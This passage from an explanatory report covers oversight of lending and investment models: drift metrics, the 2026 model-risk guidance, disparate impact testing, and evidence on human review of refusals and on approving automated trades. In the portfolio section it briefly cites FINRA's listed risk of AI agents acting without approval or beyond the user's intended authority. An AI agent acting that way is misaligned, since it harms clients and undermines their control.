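**Monitoring for drift.** Loan outcomes take months or years to arrive, so lenders also watch for changes in the people applying. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (current share − original share) × ln(current share / original share)

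Suppose 30% of applicants had low scores when the lender built its model, 40% had middling scores and 30% had high ones. The shares are now 50%, 35% and 15%. The three bands add 0.102, 0.007 and 0.104 to the population stability index, for a total of 0.21. By convention, lenders treat a figure below 0.10 as a minor shift and one above 0.25 as a major one, so this lender should investigate. The index only shows that the mix of applicants has changed. It would stay at zero if the same kinds of people applied but began to default more often.

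Under the guidance, the people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer might spot the fault in the 10% band but be unable to get it fixed. A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely until validation is complete.

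### What changed between 2011 and 2026

On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance from 2011. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Assets of $1 billion or more | Assets above $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including purely mathematical ones | Complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories |
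| Validation | Three parts, with detailed procedures such as checking computer code and analysing staff overrides | The same three parts, with few specific procedures |
| Validators' independence | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigour of the review matters more than the bank's structure |
| Status | Guidance, which examiners applied more strictly than intended | Explicitly non-binding |
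| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Non-compliance with the new guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. A bank could now put its validators in the developers' team without contradicting the guidance, as long as their reviews remained rigorous. An examiner who thought the reviews were no longer rigorous would have to show an unsafe practice, which is harder than showing that the validators lack a separate reporting line.

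The narrower definition of a model still covers a points scorecard, because developers estimate its weights statistically, but it excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A bank's rule that automatically refuses applicants after a bankruptcy, or the trade-size formula for a 60/40 portfolio, would therefore probably fall outside the guidance. An error in either could do as much damage as an error in a scorecard.

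The main argument for the change is cost. Orrick reports that the 2011 guidance led to heavy spending on fixed validation cycles and documentation, and that small banks in particular felt pressure to do more than regulators intended. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, says the agency had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

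### Supervising the systems the guidance leaves out

The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". They said they would soon publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that they were still planning the request on 12 June. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology.

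The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, agreed that rules written for older statistical models fit language models badly, but objected that the regulators had removed them without replacing them. Examiners would still ask how a bank tests its AI agents, and the bank would have to guess what answer was good enough.

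CNA reported, citing unnamed sources, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks during routine examinations to map their use of AI in areas such as lending.

The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework bases the intensity of controls on the harm a failure could cause, so a simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Its examples put real-time credit decisions in the most critical of four tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The assessment includes whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. An OCC-supervised bank therefore cannot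 expect good test results alone to satisfy an examiner.

The framework creates no new requirements and does not bind examiners of banks outside the OCC's supervision. Pape (2026) notes in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so state examiners may ask about AI at many lenders for which the federal guidance has little relevance.

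The state questions begin with where a firm uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* says that a bank or non-bank lender that claims to use none may still have to produce its software and vendor lists, its approved tools and its records of recent system changes. A vendor may have added AI in a routine update, and the lender cannot validate a model it does not know it has.

### Comparing results between groups

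A model can pass validation and still refuse one group much more often than another. The simplest test compares approval rates. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, the ratio is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80. Under American employment guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign, and many lenders have adopted that threshold. This lender just passes, but if it approved 47% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.78 and the lender would fail.

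The ratio is less reliable when the groups are small. If the model treated both groups alike, a gap of 12 percentage points or more would still occur by chance about 9% of the time with 100 applicants in each group, but almost never with 1,000.

The ratio can also hide a large difference when a lender approves nearly everyone. Approval rates of 99% and 96% give a ratio of 0.97, which looks harmless, but the second group is four times as likely to be refused. Outside mortgage lending, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race, so testers have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to all of these figures.

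A gap in approval rates between groups may reflect real differences in income or debt, so testers also compare error rates. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the lender knows how many in each would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 480 |
| Approved and repaid | 570 | 456 |
| Default rate among borrowers | 5% | 5% |
| Would repay if approved | 900 | 800 |
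| Of these, refused | 330 (37%) | 344 (43%) |

Approved borrowers are equally likely to default in either group, but a creditworthy person in Group B is more likely to be refused than one in Group A. When groups differ in their underlying risk, no realistic model can make all such measures equal at once. Further testing cannot determine which kind of equality to aim for, so the lender has to decide and defend its choice.

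### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Until 2026, under the official commentary on Regulation B, a practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. This gave lenders a reason to look for an alternative model that was about as accurate but had less disparate impact.

A developer can search by removing or replacing inputs one at a time. She can also have the computer train many models, telling it to minimise:

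prediction error + λ × gap between groups

With λ at zero, this produces the ordinary model. As λ rises, the computer accepts more prediction error in return for a smaller gap. The program needs data on group membership during training, but the finished model does not use it to score applicants. The search might produce these candidates:

| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.80 |
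| Alternative 1 | 0.778 | 0.87 |
| Alternative 2 | 0.765 | 0.93 |

Disputes usually concern a model like Alternative 1. If each AUC has a margin of error of 0.005, an advocate for borrowers can argue that nobody has shown any loss of accuracy. The lender can reply that its best estimate is still a loss, and that small losses add up over millions of loans. Testing both models on the same borrowers helps, because the difference between their AUCs is then usually less uncertain than either AUC alone. The developer should also confirm the result on data she did not use in the search, since the best of 1,000 candidates may have scored highest partly by luck.

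**The Upstart monitorship.** Upstart, an American company whose machine learning model helps banks make personal loans, was publicly involved in this debate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform had offered worse terms to a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model.

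The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants, and looked for alternative models. Upstart had opened its model to an unusual degree of outside testing, but the company and the monitor could not agree on whether a model with smaller disparities performed well enough to replace the existing one. They disagreed about how to measure a loss of accuracy and how much of it a lender should have to accept, and no regulator had set a standard. The monitor's final report, in March 2024, recorded the impasse.

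### Who asks for these tests now

In April 2026, the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which took away much of the federal pressure to run group tests. The law firm Steptoe describes the change as part of a coordinated effort. The OCC had deleted disparate impact from its fair lending handbook in July 2025, and the Department of Justice had removed it from some of its civil rights regulations that December. Disparate impact remains part of federal housing law, where the Supreme Court upheld it in 2015, so mortgage lenders still have a federal reason to test.

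Several states have moved the other way. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules on disparate impact, including in lending, under its own discrimination law. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it does not cover loans. Steptoe concludes that the risk for lenders has shifted from federal supervision to state enforcement and private lawsuits.

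In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that she alleged had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which she said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. An automatic rule also refused some people because of their immigration status. Earnest agreed to a programme of testing and internal controls. Because the company settled, no court ruled on whether using the college default rate was unlawful or what test would have been sufficient.

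A lender that operates across the country will probably keep testing, since it cannot easily run one model for New Jersey and another for Texas, but it has less reason to act on the results. Replacing a model to narrow a racial gap might protect the lender from a claim in NewJersey, but a federal official might see the same change as a decision made because of race. A federal regulator can also examine a lender routinely, whereas a state attorney general often learns of a problem only after complaints, and a private claimant must first obtain the lender's data.

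### Three objections

Testing complements the adverse action notice but cannot replace it, because an applicant cannot learn from a model's average performance why she was refused. If the credit bureau has mixed up her file with a stranger's, a well-validated model will refuse her, correctly for the data it received, and only a statement of reasons would prompt her to check her file. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that an explanation is little use if the model behind it is unsound.

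Group tests are also limited by the lack of repayment records for refused applicants. In the group example, the lender would know that 5% of its borrowers in each group had defaulted, but not that 900 people in one group and 800 in the other would have repaid, so it could not calculate the most troubling figures in the table, 37% and 43%. Some lenders look at how refused applicants repaid loans elsewhere, but this covers only people whom another lender accepted.

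Lending to a random sample of refused applicants, as in the proposed trial of readable and complex models, need not cost much. Suppose a lender makes 500 such loans of $2,000 each, a quarter of the borrowers default, and it loses 80% of the balance on each default. It would lose $200,000 and learn the default rate to within about four percentage points. To compare two groups, it would need a sample that size from each. Defaulting would also damage the borrowers' credit records.

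The hardest objection to answer is that testing can miss rare failures. If a tester checks 3,000 random applications and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.1%. For a lender with five million applications a year, that would be 5,000 serious errors. Testers are more likely to catch rare failures if they seek out difficult cases, such as mixed-up credit files or applicants with no recorded income, but they can only seek out the kinds of failure they have thought of.

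Systems built on language models make this worse, because their answers vary and a vendor can change them with an update. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC's framework recognises that a single validation may not be enough for such systems. The framework also suggests that banks monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The American Banker article says that when several agents work in sequence, each one takes the previous one's output as its input. If the first misreads an applicant's income, the second may calculate her debt ratio correctly from the wrong figure and the third may refuse her in line with policy. Separate tests of the second and third agents would find nothing wrong,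 so the lender has to test the whole sequence, and test it again whenever a vendor changes any part of it.

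## The case for human review of refusals

The main argument for human review of refusals is that people can find facts that were missing from the model's data. A reviewer reading a refused applicant's file can notice an error that no tester thought to look for, such as a stranger's debts in the applicant's credit record, and can call the applicant to ask about it.

Since 2010, Ireland has had a state-backed reviewer for small firms and farms whose banks refuse them credit. The Irish Farmers Journal's *The Credit Review Office* describes a farmer with generally healthy accounts whose direct debits bounced a few times because regular transfers from another account arrived too late. The farmer moved the transfers earlier and got an overdraft. A model that only counts bounced payments cannot distinguish this farmer from someone who has run out of money. In another case, a farmer needed less than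 €50,000 to finish a shed, and the bank reversed its refusal after receiving more information.

A reviewer also takes responsibility for the decision. She signs it, may have to defend it to the applicant, and can lose her job over it. *Better together* points out that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to fairness in *SCHUFA* and in a ruling on airline passenger data. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, call human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

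### Approval, referral and review on request

Some lenders require a person to approve every decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender that does this. Its AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and records the reasons. The lender had automated all its decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought loan officers back partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how far it could offset risk by charging more.

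Interviewing every applicant is expensive, so a lender may refer only borderline cases, such as a mortgage applicant with a score of 660, to an underwriter. The underwriter has more time for each file but never sees the mistakes the model makes with high confidence. For example, the system might automatically refuse an applicant whose mixed-up credit file gave her a score of 480.

Most legal rights to human review are rights to review on request, which begins after the refusal. Barclays' *Alternative financing* promises business customers a review by a lending specialist who had no part in the refusal, and a written answer within 30 days. The applicant can bring new evidence, and the bank spends time only on refusals that applicants dispute. However, people who don't know they can ask, or who assume the computer must be right, get no review.

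### Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

The usual worry about human review is automation bias. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) measured it in debt cases, where reviewers check a creditor's paperwork before a court rules against a debtor who has not responded. Without help, reviewers were right 78% of the time about the last payment date and the time limit for suing, and with AI help their accuracy rose to just under 90%. But when the AI was wrong, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than people working alone.

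Better AI could make this problem worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which reviewers have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves. A very accurate system can then produce worse joint decisions than a weaker one that keeps people alert.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on lending and hiring, which found a different problem. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan, tripled it and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent,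 Germans. The "fair" models excluded gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Those with AI saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

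The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians. But the professionals picked an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better. Reviewers can therefore reject much of a model's good advice and still adopt some of its bias.

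This experiment is good evidence that a warning and a right to override are not enough to prevent discrimination. It does not test the main argument for review, because the professionals saw the same facts as the AI and could not speak to anyone.

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in real car lending, in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit per loan than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for lenders that refer their hardest cases to people. However, the experiment did not test people reviewing an algorithm's refusals.

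The Chinese lender comes closer, since its officers could reverse the AI. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on 18,490 loans with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. Their introduction calls the officers' average contribution positive, but their results table gives a mean of −0.5% of the amount lent. The officers beat the AI on 52% of loans, but a few large losses pulled the average down. The data cover only approved loans, so they do not show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.

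Officers did better when their notes contained facts from outside the data, such as a family member's promise to help with repayments or an explanation of a lawsuit. Each measure of these outside facts was associated with a gain of up to about 0.5% of the amount lent. Officers did worse when they shared a home town with the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours or around holidays. Some of these losses were larger than the gains, at up to about 1.6%.

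Suppliers who sell on credit may be better placed to add such facts, because they trade with the customer. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a randomly chosen half of a large group of these suppliers a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. According to Sutherland's (2021) summary of the results in *Technology is changing lending*, these adjustments preceded bigger orders and larger falls in late payment.

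Reviewers also differ. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive algorithmic advice, cites evidence that only some of them outperform the algorithm. In one sentencing study it covers, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. In lending, *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. It also warns that a reviewer given a borderline case may refuse someone the model would have approved. A lender that wants referral to help applicants could let reviewers reverse only refusals.

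### Whether explanations help reviewers

Two field experiments from 2025 suggest that explanations can help reviewers reject bad advice. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people and algorithms evaluate loan applications together, varying how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or algorithms alone, and disagreement was most useful when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. For example, an evaluator might notice that a model recommended refusal but listed mostly favourable factors as its reasons.

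In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Lu said that showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons hardly increased the number of overrides but made them more accurate. Evaluators approved more good applicants without approving many more bad ones. But too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, worked with a large Asian microloan company. Reviewers did not improve on the machine when they had only a large amount of information or only the machine's explanation. With both, they reduced defaults significantly compared with the machine alone, and gender gaps also narrowed. The explanation prompted them to reconsider the case, and they could check it against the additional information.

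Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants failed to spot and improve incorrect recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study also saw explanations, but followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. These results are compatible with the 2025 experiments if an explanation helps only people who have other evidence about the case. A reviewer who receives only a score and a list of reasons cannot tell a correct reason from a false one.

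### An example with 10,000 refusals

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants, and 500 of them would have met its standards if it had known all the facts. Reviewers read every file and reverse 40% of the wrong refusals and 3% of the correct ones.

The reviewers overturn 40% of the 500 wrong refusals and 3% of the 9,500 correct ones, so they approve 200 applicants whom the lender should have accepted and 285 whom it was right to refuse. Errors rise from 500 to 585, made up of 300 wrong refusals that the reviewers missed and 285 mistaken approvals. Before counting the reviewers' pay, review is still worthwhile if a wrong refusal does at least 1.43 times as much harm as a mistaken approval. The lender and the applicant may weigh the two errors differently, since the lender bears the loss on a bad loan and the applicant bears most of the harm of a wrong refusal.

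The balance changes if the lender reviews only the refusals that applicants contest, and much depends on who contests.

| Who gets a review | Files | Good reversals | Bad reversals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Everyone refused | 10,000 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| One in ten, regardless of merit | 1,000 | 20 | about 29 | about 509 |
| Half of those wrongly refused and 1,000 others | 1,250 | 100 | 30 | 430 |

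If people contest refusals regardless of merit, the proportion of good reversals stays the same and the lender reviews fewer files. If those with a good case are more likely to contest, most reversals are good. With these reviewers, the total number of errors falls only if more than 7% of the refusals they read are wrong. At 30 minutes a file, reviewing every refusal takes 25 hours for each good reversal, compared with about six hours in the last row.

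The saving leaves half of the wrongly refused applicants in the last row without a review. They may be the people with the least time or confidence to complain. An adverse action notice with clear reasons would help some of them recognise an error, which can make review on request more effective. The calculation assumes that reviewers do as well on contested files as on others. New evidence from applicants could raise the 40%, while persistent complaints could raise the 3%.

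### How often reviewers overturn refusals

Published reversal rates for small businesses are much higher than in this example. The Irish reviewer had completed 305 cases by February 2014, according to figures given to Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2014). It sided with the borrower in 167 (55%), and the banks then reversed 160 of those refusals.

The rate has since stayed high. The Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste Simon Harris and Minister Robert Troy welcome the enactment* puts it at almost 60% of appeals since 2010. An earlier government count found 597 of 1,014 completed cases, including some in which the bank only had to reconsider later if the business met agreed targets. Banks may decline a recommendation, but a 2026 law requires them to give reasons, as McCann FitzGerald's *Credit Review Act 2026 Commenced* explains.

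The banks' own reviewers reversed refusals less often than the outside reviewer did. Between 2010 and 2015, Bank of Ireland upheld 130 of 761 internal appeals, or 17%, and AIB upheld 366 of just over 1,200, or about 30%, according to O'Donoghue, in *Bank of Ireland almost always sticks to its guns*. By early 2014, the outside reviewer had sided with borrowers in 57% of its Bank of Ireland cases and 53% of its AIB cases. The internal and external cases are not identical, but the gap suggests that a reviewer's independence affects the outcome.

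In the United Kingdom, large banks set up a common appeals process for business loans in 2011, under an independent reviewer. Applicants won almost 40% of appeals at first, almost 32% of 3,518 appeals in the year to March 2014 (The Independent, *Small talk*), and 20.8% in the following months (City AM, *Banks treat small firms better as fewer loan rejections overturned*). The reviewer attributed the fall to better decisions by the banks. Publicity may also have attracted weaker appeals, since there was a campaign to tell more firms about the scheme (Law Society of Scotland, *Loosening the purse strings*). Automation was already a source of complaints. The reviewer found that banks often rejected small firms automatically because of their owners' personal credit scores, sometimes without a proper look at the business plan (BizSpace, *Business funding*).

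These rates come from people who chose to appeal, and many of the cases predate widespread use of machine learning in lending. They are weak evidence about consumer loans or insurance. A high rate also doesn't prove that the reversals were right, which would require the repayment records of the borrowers who won. An ombudsman's figures may not measure wrong refusals. *Concerns about lending decisions*, from New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, says that the scheme can investigate administrative errors in an application, but not a bank's commercial judgement.

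### What effective review requires

A review can change outcomes only if the reviewer has the authority, time, training and information to disagree with the model, and will not suffer for doing so. An auditor can check each of these conditions.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to approve the loan herself | Count the reversals that managers later blocked |
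| Time | Long enough to read the evidence and hear the applicant | Compare time spent per file with what an experienced underwriter needs, and look for fewer reversals at busy times |
| Training | Knowledge of lending and of the model's inputs and limits | Slip test files with known errors into her work and count how many she finds |
| Information | Documents and the applicant's account as well as the score | Check which records she opened and whether her reasons cite them |
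| No penalty for disagreeing | Pay and targets that do not fall when she overrides the model | Compare the pay and ratings of equally accurate reviewers with different reversal rates |

The August 2026 draft of Colorado's rules, as summarised by the law firm Duane Morris, lists many of the necessary records. Firms would have had to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the time of the review, the available evidence and written reasons for the result. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Firms would also have had to protect the reviewer from retaliation and from pressure by senior management.

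The same draft would have barred reviewers from using automated decision tools. The ban would limit automation bias, but the debt experiment suggests that it could also make reviews less accurate. A firm could instead have the reviewer record her own view before she sees any automated advice.

Test files are especially useful because ordinary records seldom show whether a reviewer was right. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that it is hard to prove a machine had undue influence when nobody knows the correct outcome, and harder still in cases of discrimination, which European courts judge largely by context. With a test file, the auditor knows the correct outcome in advance. Relying on reversal rates alone would reward a reviewer who overturned refusals at random.

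Reviewers' pay needs particular care because rewarding loan quality can have mixed effects. In July 2024 the Chinese lender began to count the quality of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. Personal ties and approval targets then did less damage, and outside information became more valuable, but the effects of algorithm aversion and fatigue got worse. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether they had been right. A lender that wants reviewers to correct unfair refusals therefore has to make doing so part of their job.

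### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 40 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the employee who has the final say. If she misses an error, she takes the blame, and the agency and its supplier avoid the question of whether they should have used the algorithm. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

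Lenders can misuse review in the same way. Suppose a model wrongly refuses thousands of people with short credit histories. The lender could give each of them a reviewer with three minutes per file, and describe every decision as subject to human judgement. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises Green's comments on Google's email systems, including his similar point that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

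One reply is that oversight sometimes works. The Parliament Magazine cites British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice, and proposes that the law require tests of human oversight. Walter similarly argues that firms should use human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case in question. Both positions are close to Green's, since he also wants evidence before anyone relies on oversight.

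A stronger reply is that Green mainly objects to using oversight as a reason to adopt an algorithm. An applicant with a mixed-up credit file still needs someone who can correct the decision, even if the lender should never have used the model. His objection is weaker against review on request, where the applicant brings evidence and the Irish figures show that reviewers do reverse refusals. But a lender should not treat a reversed refusal as proof that the model is acceptable. If reviewers keep reversing refusals for the same reason, the lender should fix the model for everyone, including applicants who never complained.

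### A field trial of human review

A trial would need a lender that refuses tens of thousands of people a year. The trial would randomly assign refused applicants to no review, review on request, or review of every refusal, and follow the resulting loans for about two years.

Any review that reverses refusals will help some people who would have repaid, so counting them is not enough to justify review. The lender could also help such people by lowering its cut-off. To compare the two, it would approve as many extra applicants in the group without review as the reviewers did in theirs, choosing those who had scored just below the cut-off and offering them the same loan sizes and terms. If the reviewers' borrowers defaulted less often, the reviewers would have found something the model missed. If the default rates were equal, lowering the cut-off would achieve the same result without the cost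 of reviewers.

The trial would need about 900 loans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 15% and 20%. At the reversal rate in the example, reviewers would have to read nearly 19,000 refusals to produce that many loans. The lender would also make small loans to a random sample of applicants whose refusals the reviewers had confirmed, to find out how many good borrowers the reviewers had missed. It would report all results separately by sex and ethnic group, in case reviewers had replaced the model's bias with their own.

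Within the review groups, half of the reviewers, chosen at random, would see the model's reasons, and all the reviewers would receive some test files with known errors. If those who saw the reasons caught fewer errors, the lender should withhold the reasons until each reviewer has recorded her own decision.

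## How automated portfolios are explained and approved

A refused borrower can ask for a review weeks later, but an investor who objects to a trade may find that prices have moved and that reversing it would cost money or create a tax bill. She and her adviser therefore have to settle in advance what a person will approve. Some argue that a person should approve each trade. Others would have a person approve the portfolio's goals and limits, called a mandate, and let the system trade alone within them. Investment firms offered both arrangements long before AI. In an advisory service the client decides on each recommendation, and in a discretionary service the manager decides.

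### Approving trades or approving a mandate

A client who sees an order before it reaches the market can add facts that the system lacks. For example, she may want to keep £48,000 in cash because she plans to buy a house next month. She can also catch a misunderstanding, such as an AI agent buying 200 Ford shares when she meant $200 worth. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokers. The *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report covers both problems, listing acting without human approval and exceeding the user's intended authority among the risks of AI agents.

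Approval takes little effort when trades are rare. The start-up Podium Markets AI has an assistant that studies a customer's holdings at several brokers and proposes trades, but the customer must approve every purchase and sale, according to Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*.

The best argument for approving a mandate rather than each order is that people make poor decisions when markets fall. A client who agreed to a 60/40 portfolio when markets were calm may refuse to buy shares after a 20% fall, and then she no longer has the portfolio she chose. Checking every order is also slow. If a firm has 50,000 clients and a rebalance produces four orders for each, spending 30 seconds on each order would take about 1,700 hours. Prices also move while an order waits, and a 2% rise in shares adds £960 to a £48,000 purchase.

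For some investors, approving each trade creates a legal problem. Insiders at American companies can trade under Rule 10b5-1 by fixing a formula in advance or by delegating to someone who has no inside information. According to Mondaq, the insider must keep no influence over whether, when or how the trades happen. An executive who had to confirm each sale would keep that influence, possibly while knowing financial results that were not yet public.

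A mandate protects the client only if someone can check a trade against it, as with "keep shares between 55% and 65%" but not "manage prudently". The mandate could also require the client's approval for a few exceptions, such as any trade above a tenth of the portfolio or the first purchase of a new type of asset. The client would then get few enough requests to read them properly.

### Breaking one trade into its causes

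A firm can explain a rule-based rebalancer's trade exactly, even when the trade has several simultaneous causes. Suppose the 60/40 portfolio has fallen to £880,000, with £480,000 in shares. On the same day, a better forecast leads the firm to raise the target for shares from 60% to 63%, and the client asks to withdraw £20,000. Her mandate caps shares at 62%, and selling more than £63,200 of bonds would push her taxable gains above her yearly allowance.

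| Cause | Calculation | Effect on the share purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Drift from the 60% target | 0.60 × £880,000 − £480,000 | +£48,000 |
| New forecast | 0.03 × £880,000 | +£26,400 |
| Withdrawal | 0.63 × −£20,000 | −£12,600 |
| Cap on shares | −0.01 × £860,000 | −£8,600 |
| Tax limit on bond sales | £63,200 − £73,200 | −£10,000 |
| Final order | | £43,200 |

The final order is close to the £48,000 needed to correct drift alone. A client who read only "we rebalanced your portfolio after a market fall" would find the size plausible and would not learn that the firm had changed its forecast.

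The firm also has to choose the order of the steps. If it applied the cap before the forecast, the target would still be 60%, so the cap would seem to have no effect, and the forecast would add £17,600 instead of £26,400. Shapley values would avoid the choice by averaging over all orders, but a fixed, published order is easier for a client to check.

Some trades have no market cause. In one of Mondaq's examples, an executive tells an agent to keep shares in her employer below 25% of her portfolio. The agent monitors £1 million, including £250,000 of those shares. She then moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent does not monitor. The shares now make up 31% of the measured portfolio, so the agent starts selling and would have to sell £50,000 to return to 25%. The explanation "Your shares exceeded their limit" would be true but would omit the transfer. If she moved the cash knowing that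 bad results were coming and that the transfer would trigger a sale, she may have used inside information without ordering a trade. A useful record therefore shows who changed each input and when.

### Optimisers that magnify small changes

An optimiser computes the target weights itself from forecasts of return and risk. The usual method, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952, looks for the best balance between the two. If a client splits her money between funds A and B, and both are equally volatile, the weight of fund A is:

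weight of A = ½ + (forecast return of A − forecast return of B) / (2γσ²(1 − ρ))

Here γ measures her aversion to risk, σ is the volatility of each fund and ρ is the correlation between them. Suppose γ is 5, volatility is 20% and correlation is 0.95, which would be typical of two similar share funds. If both forecasts are 6%, she holds half of each fund. If the forecast for fund A rises to 6.5%, its weight rises to 75%. With £528,000 in shares, the optimiser would switch £132,000 from fund B to fund A. If the correlation were 0.5, the same change in the forecast would raise the weight only to 52.5%. Switching between close substitutes adds little risk, so a small difference in forecasts can justify a large trade.

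"Our forecast for fund A rose by half a percentage point" would be a faithful explanation of the trade. A counterfactual would be just as easy to give, since there would have been no trade without the new forecast. But neither shows whether the forecast should have been given so much weight. Even with 20 years of returns, an estimate of the gap between these two funds' average returns would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, nearly three times the change that caused the trade. If the forecast is right, the switch is worth about £330 a year to the client after allowing for risk, but trading costs of 0.1% on both the sale and the purchase would come to £264.

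Developers reduce this instability by capping weights, penalising each trade, or averaging new forecasts with old ones. These fixes make the portfolio steadier but add causes that the explanation must cover. A firm that uses an optimiser should therefore report both the causes of a trade and how much the trade would have changed under slightly different forecasts.

### Agents that interpret a goal

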